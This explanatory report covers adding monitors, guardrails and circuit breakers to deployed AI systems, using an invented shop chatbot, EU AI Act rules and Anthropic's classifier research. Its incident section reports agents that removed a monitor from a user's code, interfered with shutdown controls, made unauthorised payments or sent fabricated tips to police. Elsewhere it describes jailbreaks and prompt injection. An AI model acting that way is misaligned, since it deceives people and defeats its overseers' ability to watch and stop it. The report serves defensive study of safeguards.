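# Adding monitoring, guardrails and circuit breakers to AI systems already in use

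## What does retrofitting an AI system mean?

Retrofitting an AI system means adding a kind of safeguard that its original design lacked, after people have started to use it. The word comes from engineering, as when owners retrofit sprinklers to old office blocks. The safeguard may be a filter that blocks harmful text, a monitor that alerts staff to odd behaviour, or a mechanism that halts the system. The need often arises because AI products change after launch. A company may release a chatbot that only answers questions and later connect it to software that cancels orders and moves money.

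ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for people who write safety standards, ranks inherently safe design first, guards and protective devices second, and information for users last. Safe design ranks first because a property built into a product will probably keep working, while even a well-designed guard can fail or be bypassed. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) apply this ranking to the most capable general-purpose AI, placing changes to the training data and the model above the filters and monitors around them. Most retrofits belong to the lower-ranked group, but they spare the developer the expense of retraining the model. The ranking is also less certain for AI than for machinery, since Ziosi and colleagues report that determined users can often restore abilities that developers tried to remove from a model.

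### The parts of a deployed system

A retrofit changes an AI system, which includes more than the model. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found that the usual definitions do not clearly distinguish models from systems. They propose defining a model narrowly as the trained parameters (the numbers set during training) and the architecture needed to run them. The system is the model plus an interface, the configuration and anything else the developer has connected.

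By that test, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) is outside the model, as is a database from which the system fetches documents while it answers. A small trained adapter that adjusts the model's parameters is part of the model. Filters are a borderline case, because a filter is a component of the system but may have trained parameters of its own. The industry's labels have also shifted from model to system, with OpenAI publishing a "model card" for GPT-3 but "system cards" from GPT-4 onward.

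In this report, a deployed system is a model together with its prompts, data sources, tools, surrounding software and users, once people rely on it. This report adds users to the definition by Sun and colleagues, who treat what a user types as transient data. Users matter because the same software can be harmless with one group and dangerous with another. Use inside the developer's own company also counts as deployment, because the most advanced systems are often used there first.

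Adding a safeguard to one part of an AI system can leave other parts unchanged. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train its model, and the service returned after OpenAI added disclosures. Sun and colleagues point out that the disclosures changed the service, but the data may have stayed embedded in the model.

In this invented example, an online shop launches a text-only customer-support chatbot. A model from an outside developer answers questions about deliveries and returns, and the shop supplies the system prompt, a collection of help pages and a chat window on its website. At this stage, the chatbot can do harm only through what it writes.

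Some months later the shop connects four tools, which are pieces of software that the model can call. They look up orders, change delivery addresses, cancel orders and pay refunds. The assistant is now an agent, a system that takes a series of actions beyond answering in text. Later the shop adds eight more tools, bringing the total to 12. The new ones search past messages, read attachments, check stock, book couriers, send emails, apply discounts, edit account details and close tickets. The shop designed its limited original safeguards for the chatbot.

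### Where a safeguard can attach

There are five places to add a safeguard to an AI system. The last is the trajectory, the full record of an agent's steps on a task (messages, reasoning, tool calls and results).

| Place | What the safeguard works on | In the support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model | The user's message and any documents fetched for the answer | Rejecting a message that tries to override the shop's instructions |
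| Inside the model | The parameters, or the internal numerical states that arise while the model runs | Retraining the model, or reading its states with an activation probe (a small classifier) |
| After the model | The reply, before the customer receives it | Removing another customer's address from the text |
| Around actions | Each tool call and the result that comes back | Checking the amount before a refund goes out |
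| Over the whole run | The trajectory | Flagging a changed address, a cancellation and a refund within one chat |

Vendors and researchers classify the places for checks differently. Microsoft's documentation for Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, lists four: user input, tool call, tool response and output. The two tool points are for agents only and are still labelled "preview". *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, uses only input and output, counting a tool call as an output and the data a tool retrieves as an input. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, follow the agent's work from perceiving and planning through to acting and learning. Their scheme adds a check that the other two lack, which tests the plan against the rules before the agent generates any tool call.

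Actions need a separate check because text filters are poorly suited to assessing them. *AgentTrust* (2026) gives the example of a command that deletes every file on a computer. Llama Guard, a widely used classifier for harmful text, classifies the command based on the words around it, but the important fact is that nobody can undo it. In the shop's case, a text filter would have trouble distinguishing a refund to a thief from a refund to a customer if both were politely worded.

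The checks can also cover less than the map suggests. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes a toolkit in which input checks run only for the first agent in a chain and output checks run only for the agent that produces the final answer. Tool checks run only for tools to which a developer has attached them, and according to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, several built-in tools, including the one that runs shell commands, do not use this mechanism. If the shop later splits its assistant in two and passes refund cases to a second agent, the input check will not run again for that agent.

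### Monitors, guardrails and circuit breakers

A monitor observes behaviour and raises an alert, but does not block anything. A guardrail can block or change an input, an output or an action before it takes effect. A circuit breaker stops the running system when a set condition is met. In the shop, a monitor might message a supervisor when refunds run at twice their usual rate, a guardrail might block any single refund above €200, and a circuit breaker might stop the whole assistant once refunds pass €5,000 in an hour.

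Many writers use "guardrail" for all of this and more. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (2025) applies the word to "technical, procedural, and ethical boundaries" at both design time and run time, and includes real-time monitoring and human oversight. By that definition, a company with only a written policy could claim to have guardrails. The narrow sense is more useful for a retrofit, where the practical question is what happens to a bad refund just before the money is sent. It also makes a weakness of monitoring easier to see. Ziosi and colleagues write that monitoring mainly serves detection and escalation, so its value depends on whether an alert leads to a timely response, such as human review or a rollback.

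One piece of software can act as either a guardrail or a circuit breaker. A tool check in OpenAI's toolkit can allow a call, reject it with a message, or raise an error that halts the run. A separate guardrails library from OpenAI rejects the offending call by default and lets the agent continue and explain the problem to the user, but one setting makes it halt immediately instead. Rejecting the call is a guardrail in the narrow sense, and halting is a circuit breaker, whatever the product is called. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a check that can pass a tool call, block it, or return corrective feedback so that the agent can try again. If the retries run out, the check blocks the call permanently and sends a person the full history.

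In this report, "circuit breaker" means a mechanism that halts a system, and "representation rerouting" means a training method that disrupts a model's internal states when the model begins to produce harmful content. Machine-learning researchers have also called this training method a "circuit breaker", but it leaves the system around the model running.

### Before or after the action takes effect

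A check can run before or after an action takes effect, and the timing matters most when the action can't be reversed. Huang and colleagues, cited in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026), argue that intervening beforehand is often safer for this reason. The shop can reinstate a cancelled order if someone notices in time, but it will have more trouble recovering a refund from a stranger's bank account. Later checks are still useful, and Qi and colleagues include rollback, the undoing of a completed step, among an agent's safeguards, though it only helps when the step can be undone.

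A check can run before an agent's reply but after its actions. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) puts its check just before the agent's final reply and feeds it the whole trajectory. The stated reason is delay, since a long task can involve hundreds of sequential tool calls and checking each one would add a noticeable wait. This arrangement can stop a bad reply, but the tools have already run by then, so it can't prevent an action such as a refund.

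By default, OpenAI's toolkit runs its checks on user input in parallel with the agent. This saves time, but the agent may already have called tools by the time a check flags the input. Developers can instead make the agent wait for the checks to finish. OpenAI recommends this when the cost or risk of starting the agent is too high, which seems right for any system that pays out money.

The slowest kind of check before an action is human approval. OpenAI's example is a support agent with a tool for cancelling orders. When the agent proposes a cancellation, the software records a request for approval instead of cancelling the order, saves the state of the run, and resumes once someone has approved or rejected the step.

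According to *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, runtime filtering alone usually cannot make an agent safe if it has far more access than its job requires. For some of the shop's 12 tools, the better retrofit may be to remove the agent's access.

### Errors and overhead

A check's recall is the share of harmful cases it catches, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags. If 10 of the shop's 1,000 daily chats are attempts at refund fraud, a check with 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate catches nine of them. It also stops about 20 honest customers, so most of the people it stops have done nothing wrong. A stricter check would generally catch more fraud but also stop more honest customers.

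Overhead is the extra computation that a safeguard uses, as a share of the computation it monitors. For example, a check that uses one unit of computation for every 20 the assistant uses has an overhead of 5%. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* notes that checks on outputs tend to use more computation and time than checks on inputs, because they have to wait for the model's output and process more data. Overhead does not include delay, so a check with a small overhead can still hold up every reply.

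### Retrofit, patch and replacement

A patch repairs or updates something the system already has. Qi and colleagues describe EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a specially written email expose sensitive data without a click from the user. Microsoft patched it. The shop is patching when it adds a newly discovered trick to its existing filter's list, and retrofitting when it puts a check in front of the refund tool, which had none. If the shop replaces the model, the prompts, tools and checks around it may stay, but the shop can no longer assume that they work as they did.

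LangChain and LlamaIndex, two toolkits for building AI applications, have points where a developer can plug in a check but, according to *AgentTrust*, supply no safety rules of their own. Adding a check there after launch is a less clear-cut case because the toolkit already had a place for it, but it is still a retrofit because the safeguard itself was missing.

The line between modifying a model and making a new one is harder to draw, and it has legal consequences. Under the EU's AI Act, whoever substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the duties of its provider, and a company that markets a modified general-purpose model may become a provider too. Sun and colleagues discuss two proposals. Hacker and Holweg (2025) class new system prompts, retrieval from a database and light retraining as insubstantial, and heavier retraining, including reinforcement learning from human feedback,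 as substantial. Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) would judge by how much the model's behaviour has changed. Sun and colleagues object that under the first proposal people would still dispute what "substantial" means.

The dispute affects some retrofits more than others. Putting a filter in front of the shop's model doesn't change the model's parameters. Retraining the model to refuse more requests is also a retrofit, but if the retraining is extensive enough, the company may legally have produced a new model.

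## Which deployed systems need it, and which can still receive it?

An AI system may need a retrofit because it has gained new abilities, people have started to rely on it in more demanding settings, an incident has revealed a missing safeguard, or a new law requires one. Whether it can still be retrofitted depends mostly on who controls the model and the software around it.

### New tools after launch

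ChatGPT could only reply in text when OpenAI launched it in November 2022. In March 2023, OpenAI began connecting it to plugins that let it read web pages, run code and use other companies' services. *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), the announcement, acknowledged that plugins could take harmful or unintended actions. OpenAI therefore added limits that a text-only chatbot had not needed. The browsing plugin could fetch pages but not submit forms, and code ran in a sealed environment without internet access.

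OpenAI introduced these limits together with the tools. The online shop in the earlier example added tools without such limits, so its assistant needs a retrofit even though nothing has gone wrong yet.

### Use in more demanding settings

A system can also need new safeguards when its software hasn't changed. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank, points out that organisations may use a system designed for low-risk work in a high-risk area. The company that built it may have no part in that decision.

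The best-documented case of a system spreading faster than the checks on it is several years old. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, offered hospitals a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic developed the model on data from three health systems, and hundreds of hospitals later used it. The model kept its original clinical purpose as it spread, but many more patients depended on it, in hospitals unlike the ones that had supplied the data, and few outsiders had tested it.

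In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 76% to 83% in Epic's own figures. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis, or about seven false alarms for each correct one.

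*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) describes how the hospital had already switched the model off in April 2020, after the pandemic changed its mix of patients and set off spurious alerts. Epic disputed the findings of Wong and colleagues, but in October 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model and now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. The missing safeguard was a routine check of the model's accuracy in each hospital. A hospital could have added this at any time, because the check required only the model's scores and the hospital's own patient records.

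### Incidents that reveal a gap

Some gaps become visible only after something has gone wrong. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, collects cases from 2026 in which agents took unauthorised actions during training or testing. In one, an Anthropic model sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, which went undetected for 72 days. Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May. These cases point to slow detection, which a filter on the model's text would not necessarily have improved. The Vanguard USA also reported that an OpenAI agent removed a monitor from a user's code, so monitors need protection from the agents they watch.

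Nobody has a reliable count of such incidents. The Mitiga co-founder writes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 between July and October 2026, but his own count is more than 80. About half reached an outside party. The Vienna Agentic Incidents Database, described by ITWeb, has recorded 30 incidents since 2022, including deleted databases, unauthorised payments and agents that interfered with shutdown controls. The totals depend on what each compiler counts and what companies choose to disclose.

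Ordinary security software may not fill the gap. In May 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants warned that tools for monitoring networks, computers and accounts may miss changes in a model's behaviour or unauthorised actions by an agent. These tools may also miss prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Disconnecting one computer may not contain an agent either, because it can reach other tools and services. A company with good conventional security may therefore still lack the records it needs to work out what its agent did.

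### Laws that arrived after the system

A system that meets every rule at launch can also fall out of compliance later. The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer generators of synthetic text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, gives companies that had such a generator on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December 2026 to comply. Those whose generators lack marking must retrofit it by the end of this four-month transition period.

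From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus also bans AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers apps built for this purpose, and it also applies to the provider of a general image generator if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the generator lacks adequate safeguards. The European Parliament and Council list measures that could help, including training the model to refuse, prompt guardrails, output filters and abuse detection. Providers can add most of these around an existing model. To count as adequate, safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, so a filter that is adequate in 2026 may not remain so.

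### What existing agents document

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), by Staufer and colleagues, is the broadest survey of safeguards on deployed agents. It covers 30 prominent agents and draws on public documents and correspondence with developers. For 12 of the 30, the researchers found no usage monitoring, or only a notice when a user reached a usage limit. For many of the agents sold to businesses, public information did not make clear whether a customer could follow the individual steps of a run. The researchers identified four agents that acted autonomously without a documented way to stop them. On some business platforms, a customer's only options were to stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment.

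These figures are based on documents, and a developer may have a monitor or stop control that it has not written about. "Usage monitoring" is also a loose category. It could include a dashboard that counts messages, which would not reveal a fraudulent refund. Still, if the manual doesn't mention a stop control, a customer may not find one in an emergency. Testing was documented even less often than monitoring. Staufer and colleagues found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. The index describes agents as of the end of 2025, and developers may have added safeguards since.

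### Who can still change the system

A company that discovers a gap may have no access to the part of the system that it wants to change.

| Who wants to add the safeguard | What they can change | What they cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| A developer that hosts its own model | The model, prompts, filters, tools, records and user access | Output that users have already saved or acted on |
| A business that uses another company's model through an interface | Its own prompts, filters, tools, permissions and records | The model's parameters and internal states |
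| A device manufacturer | Whatever its update channel can deliver | Devices that are offline or no longer supported |
| The developer of an open-weight model | Its own hosted copies and future releases | Copies that other people have downloaded |

A developer that hosts its own model has the most options. It can retrain the model, read its internal states, put checks around it, or close the service. Because every request passes through the developer's computers, one change can reach all users at once, including those who don't want it. The developer can also watch for misuse and respond to it. The European Parliament and Council cite this advantage in explaining the new ban, saying that providers who keep effective control, for instance through a web interface, could follow up and report cases of misuse.

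The shop uses an outside developer's model through an interface, so it can only add controls around the model, such as filtering messages, restricting tools and requiring approval for refunds. It can't attach an activation probe, and it can retrain the model only if the supplier offers that service. If the supplier runs the whole agent, the shop may not even have the trajectory. The Mitiga co-founder writing in TechRadar suggests monitoring the systems on which the agent acts. The shop's payment software and order database keep their own logs, which the agent does not write. A sudden rise in refunds would appear in those logs even if the supplier shared nothing about the agent's reasoning.

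EU law entitles some businesses to help from the original provider of their AI system. When a business turns someone else's system into a high-risk one and so becomes its provider, the original provider must hand over technical documents, describe known limitations and failures, and give the business targeted access for testing. The Omnibus spelled out these obligations and attached fines to them. However, they do not apply if the original provider had clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one, so it can avoid them with a sentence in its terms. Access for testing also does not include the power to alter the model.

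Devices fall between these cases. A manufacturer may fully control its next software version but still need a way to deliver it. Carmakers with wireless updates can add a safeguard overnight, as Tesla did in its recall of about two million cars in December 2023. Without wireless updates, a manufacturer has to bring the devices in or send someone out to them. Even wireless updates miss devices that are switched off, disconnected or too old to run the new software, so the manufacturer needs to know how many devices have installed an update as well as how many were offered it.

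### Copies that nobody can recall

Releasing an open-weight model is effectively irreversible. Anyone with a copy can run it on their own computers, remove the filters that came with it and retrain it to comply with requests it used to refuse. The developer can publish a safer version but can't make people replace the old one. Researchers are trying to build safeguards that survive these changes, but if they succeed, the safeguards would protect only models released afterwards.

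In February 2023, Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who had applied for access. About a week later, someone posted the parameters online for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but it could not delete the ones people had already saved. If Meta had discovered a dangerous ability in LLaMA a month later, it could have warned people about it, but it could not have switched the model off.

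The people who run the copies can still add safeguards. A hospital that hosts an open-weight model on its own computers can retrain it, read its internal states and put filters around it, which gives it more options for a retrofit than the shop has with its supplier's model. Companies that host open-weight models for others can do the same for their customers. These safeguards protect the people who use those services, but someone who wants the model without safeguards can download a copy and run it at home.

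The European Parliament and Council require providers to take corrective measures if people get around the safeguards against sexual images, but only measures that are reasonable given how the provider released the system, such as open source. The original safeguards have to withstand only foreseeable workarounds that need no significant technical modification. The ban on use still covers anyone who deliberately generates the material, which moves part of the burden from the developer to the police and courts.

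### EU rules for systems already on the market

Article 111 of the AI Act generally exempts a high-risk system from the Act's main requirements if it was on the market or in use before they took effect and its design has not changed significantly since. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, and some AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The shop's support assistant would probably not count as high-risk, but it would if the shop used it to filter job applications.

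The Omnibus, which moved the dates, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Without it, the exemption would have closed to new systems on 2 August 2026. The table gives the current rules, combining artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* with the dates in the Omnibus.

| What is already on the market | Cut-off for counting as "already on the market" | What the owner must do |
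|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 | Comply only after a significant design change |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Comply only after a significant design change |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | The same two dates | Comply by 2 August 2030 in any case |
| AI in certain large EU databases | 2 August 2027 | Comply by 31 December 2030 |
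| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Comply by 2 August 2027 |
| Generators of synthetic content | 2 August 2026 | Mark their output by 2 December 2026 |

Lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would apply them. The postponement also exempted more systems. A company that launches a hiring system in November 2027 can now keep it outside the high-risk rules for as long as its design stays the same. Under the original dates, that system would have had to comply from its first day.

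The exemption also covers units that have not been built yet. The European Parliament and Council explain that it applies to a "type and model" of system, so eligibility depends on when the first unit went on sale. If a manufacturer sells one AI-equipped medical device in July 2028, it can go on selling identical devices for years without meeting the new requirements.

Developers that had a general-purpose model on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply by 2 August 2027, whether or not they change the model. All of them must document their models, among other duties, with some relief for open-source releases. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The developer of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded can complete the documents but has little power to reduce the risks from existing copies.

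Article 111 leaves the bans in Article 5 untouched, so an older system has no protection from the rules on sexual images.

### What counts as a significant change

How long an exemption lasts depends on what counts as a "significant change". Recital 177, an explanatory passage in the Act reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, treats the phrase as equivalent in substance to "substantial modification". The Act defines that as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original conformity assessment (the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements) and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

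This definition is hard to apply to older systems. Many of them never had a conformity assessment, because the Act did not yet require one, so there may be no original plan to compare a change with. The definition also makes no explicit exception for changes that make a system safer. Heavy retraining is more likely to meet the definition than adding a filter, so a provider that retrained a hiring model to remove a bias might have to meet every requirement for high-risk systems. An owner could therefore have a legal reason to leave an old system alone or to choose a shallow safeguard over a deep one. This is an inference from the wording, and it is too early to know whether owners will act on it.

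### The duties that would then apply

Three of the Act's requirements directly concern monitoring and stopping a system. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, and both the provider and the organisation using it must normally keep any logs they control for at least six months. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system and bring it to a safe halt with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Article 72 requires the provider to keep collecting and analysing data about the system's performance after selling it.

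Logging is often the easiest of these to add from outside, since a business can record a model's inputs and outputs. Stopping a system safely takes more work. Cutting power to the shop's assistant halfway through a refund might leave the order cancelled and the customer without a refund, so if the assistant were subject to Article 14, the shop would have to decide in advance what a safe halt meant for each tool. To monitor a system after sale, the provider needs data from its customers, which an older product may be unable to send. The Omnibus dropped a plan for a compulsory monitoring template. Instead, the European Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk rules apply.

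### Voluntary practices in the United States

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with highly capable agents. The practices concern present-day AI, although the document's title refers to "Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation". ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* attributes this wording to a recent executive order that tells federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

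The practices concern what the agencies call control incidents, in which an agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that undermine its operator's limits or oversight. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) lists unauthorised payments and messages to outsiders as examples. Operators should give an agent only the access its task needs and send its network traffic through a monitored gateway. They should also expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in the controls.

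Several of the practices would suit a system already in use because they leave the model unchanged. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes advice to place canaries, decoys that reveal when an agent has gone somewhere it should not. Operators should have a shutdown policy for unintended activity and for when a monitor fails or is tampered with, so that an agent does not keep running unmonitored. Before restarting an agent, they should confirm that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work. Senior leaders should allow a restart only if they accept the remaining risk.

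The agencies wrote the document mainly for organisations that train or test such agents, although they say it may also apply to deployers. The Mitiga co-founder objects in TechRadar that this leaves out most of the organisations that agents have harmed. He also objects to the definition of a control incident, because it treats an action caused by prompt injection as instructed. If a thief hid an instruction in an email attachment and the shop's assistant paid out a refund as a result, the shop would lose the money but the event would not count as a control incident. He also complains that the recommended monitoring covers the model, the software around it, the computer and the network, but not the accounts and access tokens through which a deployed agent acts. He works for a security company, so he has a commercial interest in the subject, but the monitoring gap matters to a business like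 the shop, which may control its agent's accounts and little else.

Earlier guidance from CISA, the NSA and partner agencies in other countries fits such a business better because it addresses organisations that adopt agents. CISA summarises the advice as limiting an agent's access to sensitive data and critical systems, using several layers of defence, and monitoring continuously. ExecutiveGov adds that organisations should deploy agents in stages. It is too late for the shop to do that, since its assistant already has all 12 tools, but the shop could withdraw the riskiest ones and restore each after adding a check.

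## How are filters put around a model already in use?

A filter for a language model is usually a classifier, a smaller model trained to sort text into categories. The developer places it between the main model and its users. The classifier scores messages and replies, and the surrounding software blocks those that score as harmful.

The best-documented example is in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which describes filters Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had already trained Claude to refuse such requests, but some users got past the refusals with jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to defeat a model's safety training. The researchers were most concerned about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a subject. A person without expertise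 would need many correct answers to make a weapon, and could use one universal jailbreak to get them all.

### Writing the policy and generating examples

The developer starts with a written policy. Anthropic's policy, which it calls a constitution, lists in plain language which kinds of content the filter should block and which it should allow. For chemical weapons, the blocked list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, while the allowed list includes high-school chemistry, cooking and the safe storage of household products. Sharma and colleagues found the allowed list essential for limiting wrongful refusals. An online shop's policy might let the assistant repeat a customer's own address but block it from revealing another customer's.

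A classifier needs many labelled examples, and a developer facing a new kind of misuse may have few real ones. Anthropic therefore used a language model to write examples, choosing a version trained to be helpful but not to refuse, since an ordinary version would have declined much of the work. This model wrote questions for each category in the policy, along with harmful and harmless answers. A second model removed any accidental refusals. The researchers then made more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also added harmless questions collected from contractors.

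This process suits a retrofit because the developer can respond to a new kind of misuse by editing the policy, generating new examples and retraining the classifier. However, Sharma and colleagues warn that training on poor examples of attacks can make a classifier worse.

### Scoring messages and unfinished replies

Anthropic's first version had two classifiers, one for the user's message and one for the model's reply. Both were Claude models that the researchers had trained further on the labelled examples. The input classifier scored the message as a whole.

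Replies are harder to check because chatbots display them as they are generated, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A filter that waited for the complete reply would prevent this. The output classifier therefore estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful, and updates this estimate after every token. If the estimate passes a threshold, the software stops the reply.

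Each training example has a single label for the whole reply, even if the first half is harmless. During training, the researchers compared the classifier's score after each token with that label and adjusted the classifier to reduce the error. They gradually switched from using the current score to using the highest score so far. This matches live use, where one high score is enough to end the reply.

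A filter that checks a reply as it is being written may still act too late. Sharma and colleagues tested this on 10,000 replies to jailbreak attempts. They took each reply that the output classifier had blocked and cut it off where the classifier's score passed the threshold. In 117 cases, about 1.2% of the attempts, the part a user would have seen already contained harmful information.

### Setting the threshold

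Lowering the threshold makes a filter stricter. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for their two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. Under one of these limits, the filters could add at most half a percentage point to the refusal rate on a public collection of longer conversations.

When harmful messages are rare, a filter that wrongly flags only 0.5% of harmless messages can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 messages a day, of which 100 are harmful. A filter that catches 95% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest will flag 95 harmful messages and about 5,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of the messages it flags are harmful.

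| Filter | Harmful messages flagged | Harmless messages flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 0.5% | 95 | About 5,000 | 1.9% |
| Catches 100%, wrongly flags 0.5% | 100 | About 5,000 | 2.0% |
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 0.05% | 95 | About 500 | 16% |

Catching every harmful message would barely change the share of flags that are correct, while cutting the false positive rate to a tenth of its original level would raise that share to 16%. The number of flags also determines how many reviewers the company needs. At two minutes per flag, reviewing the first filter's flags would take about 170 hours a day, or the full working day of 21 people.

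In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) were developing a filter for requests to help with cyberattacks. They chose its threshold by weighing false alarms against missed attacks. They counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack, because they wanted the filter almost never to interrupt ordinary users, but a false alarm on a harmless question about cybersecurity as less than half as bad.

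### Deciding what happens on a flag

A flag can lead to a refusal, a more careful check, a review by staff or an entry in a log. The right response depends partly on how often flags are wrong. If a company suspended accounts after a single flag from the first filter in the table, about 98% of those suspensions would be mistakes. Repeated flags on one account are better evidence of misuse. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post about the first version, suggests investigating users who repeatedly trigger the filter and updating the classifiers if those users have found a weakness.

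The software that acts on a filter's flag also needs testing. In Anthropic's first trial, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced the result to a programming error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged the reply, so the participant still received harmful text.

### How well the first version worked

In its first trial, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype for rewards of up to $15,000. The 183 who actively took part spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak. None of the 113 submissions got all ten answers, even when the researchers accepted answers with half the detail an unfiltered model would give.

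The prototype, however, was far too strict for real use, because it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The contest showed that a filter could resist sustained attack, but not whether one that customers would tolerate could do the same.

Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version with smaller classifiers, a longer list of allowed content and a policy covering only chemical weapons. They tested it on about 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts. According to Anthropic, 86% of the attempts succeeded against Claude alone and 4.4% succeeded with the filters. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points (about 19 conversations), which was not statistically significant. The filters added 23.7% overhead.

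These refusal figures depend on the narrow policy. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the contest's broader policy, which also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the false positive rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%. A developer who extends a filter to more subjects should measure its refusals again.

The automated test also lacked human attackers who could keep adjusting their approach. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a filtered model to the public for a week and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The demonstration was easier to attack than a real product because an automatic grader told participants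 whether the model's answers were good enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. Even so, a single universal jailbreak could be enough to give a dangerous user the answers they want, especially if its inventor shared it.

### Why the second version is cheaper

The first version checked the message and the reply separately, so it could miss harm that was clear only when the two were read together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) replaced the two classifiers with one "exchange classifier" that scores the reply in the context of the message. In tests, this halved the rate at which human attackers found serious weaknesses. It also used 50% more computation.

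The researchers offset the extra computation with a cascade. A classifier that needs little compute checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more, which makes the final decision. The first classifier can raise many false alarms because each one leads to a second check instead of a refusal. OpenAI uses a similar arrangement for biology, in which a fast classifier first identifies the topic.

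In the first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, the first-stage classifier used about a third as much compute as the second-stage one and passed on about 10% of the traffic. If a second-stage check takes one unit of compute per exchange, checking 100 exchanges that way takes 100 units. The cascade takes about 43 units, with 33 for the first-stage checks and 10 for the second-stage ones. Newer models and better engineering also reduced compute, and the updated second-stage classifier would have cut it by a factor of three even without the cascade.

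The lightweight first check ran on every exchange, so it now accounted for more than three-quarters of the cascade's compute. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced it with an activation probe, which uses almost no compute. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic on to the next check, so 100 exchanges would take roughly 5.5 units of compute instead of 43.

The table compares the systems. The first row is a rebuilt version of the original design. An attack counts as a serious weakness if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the target questions.

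| System | Computation, compared with the first design | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First design: separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 19 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 9 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 28% | 9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 5 | 0.050% |

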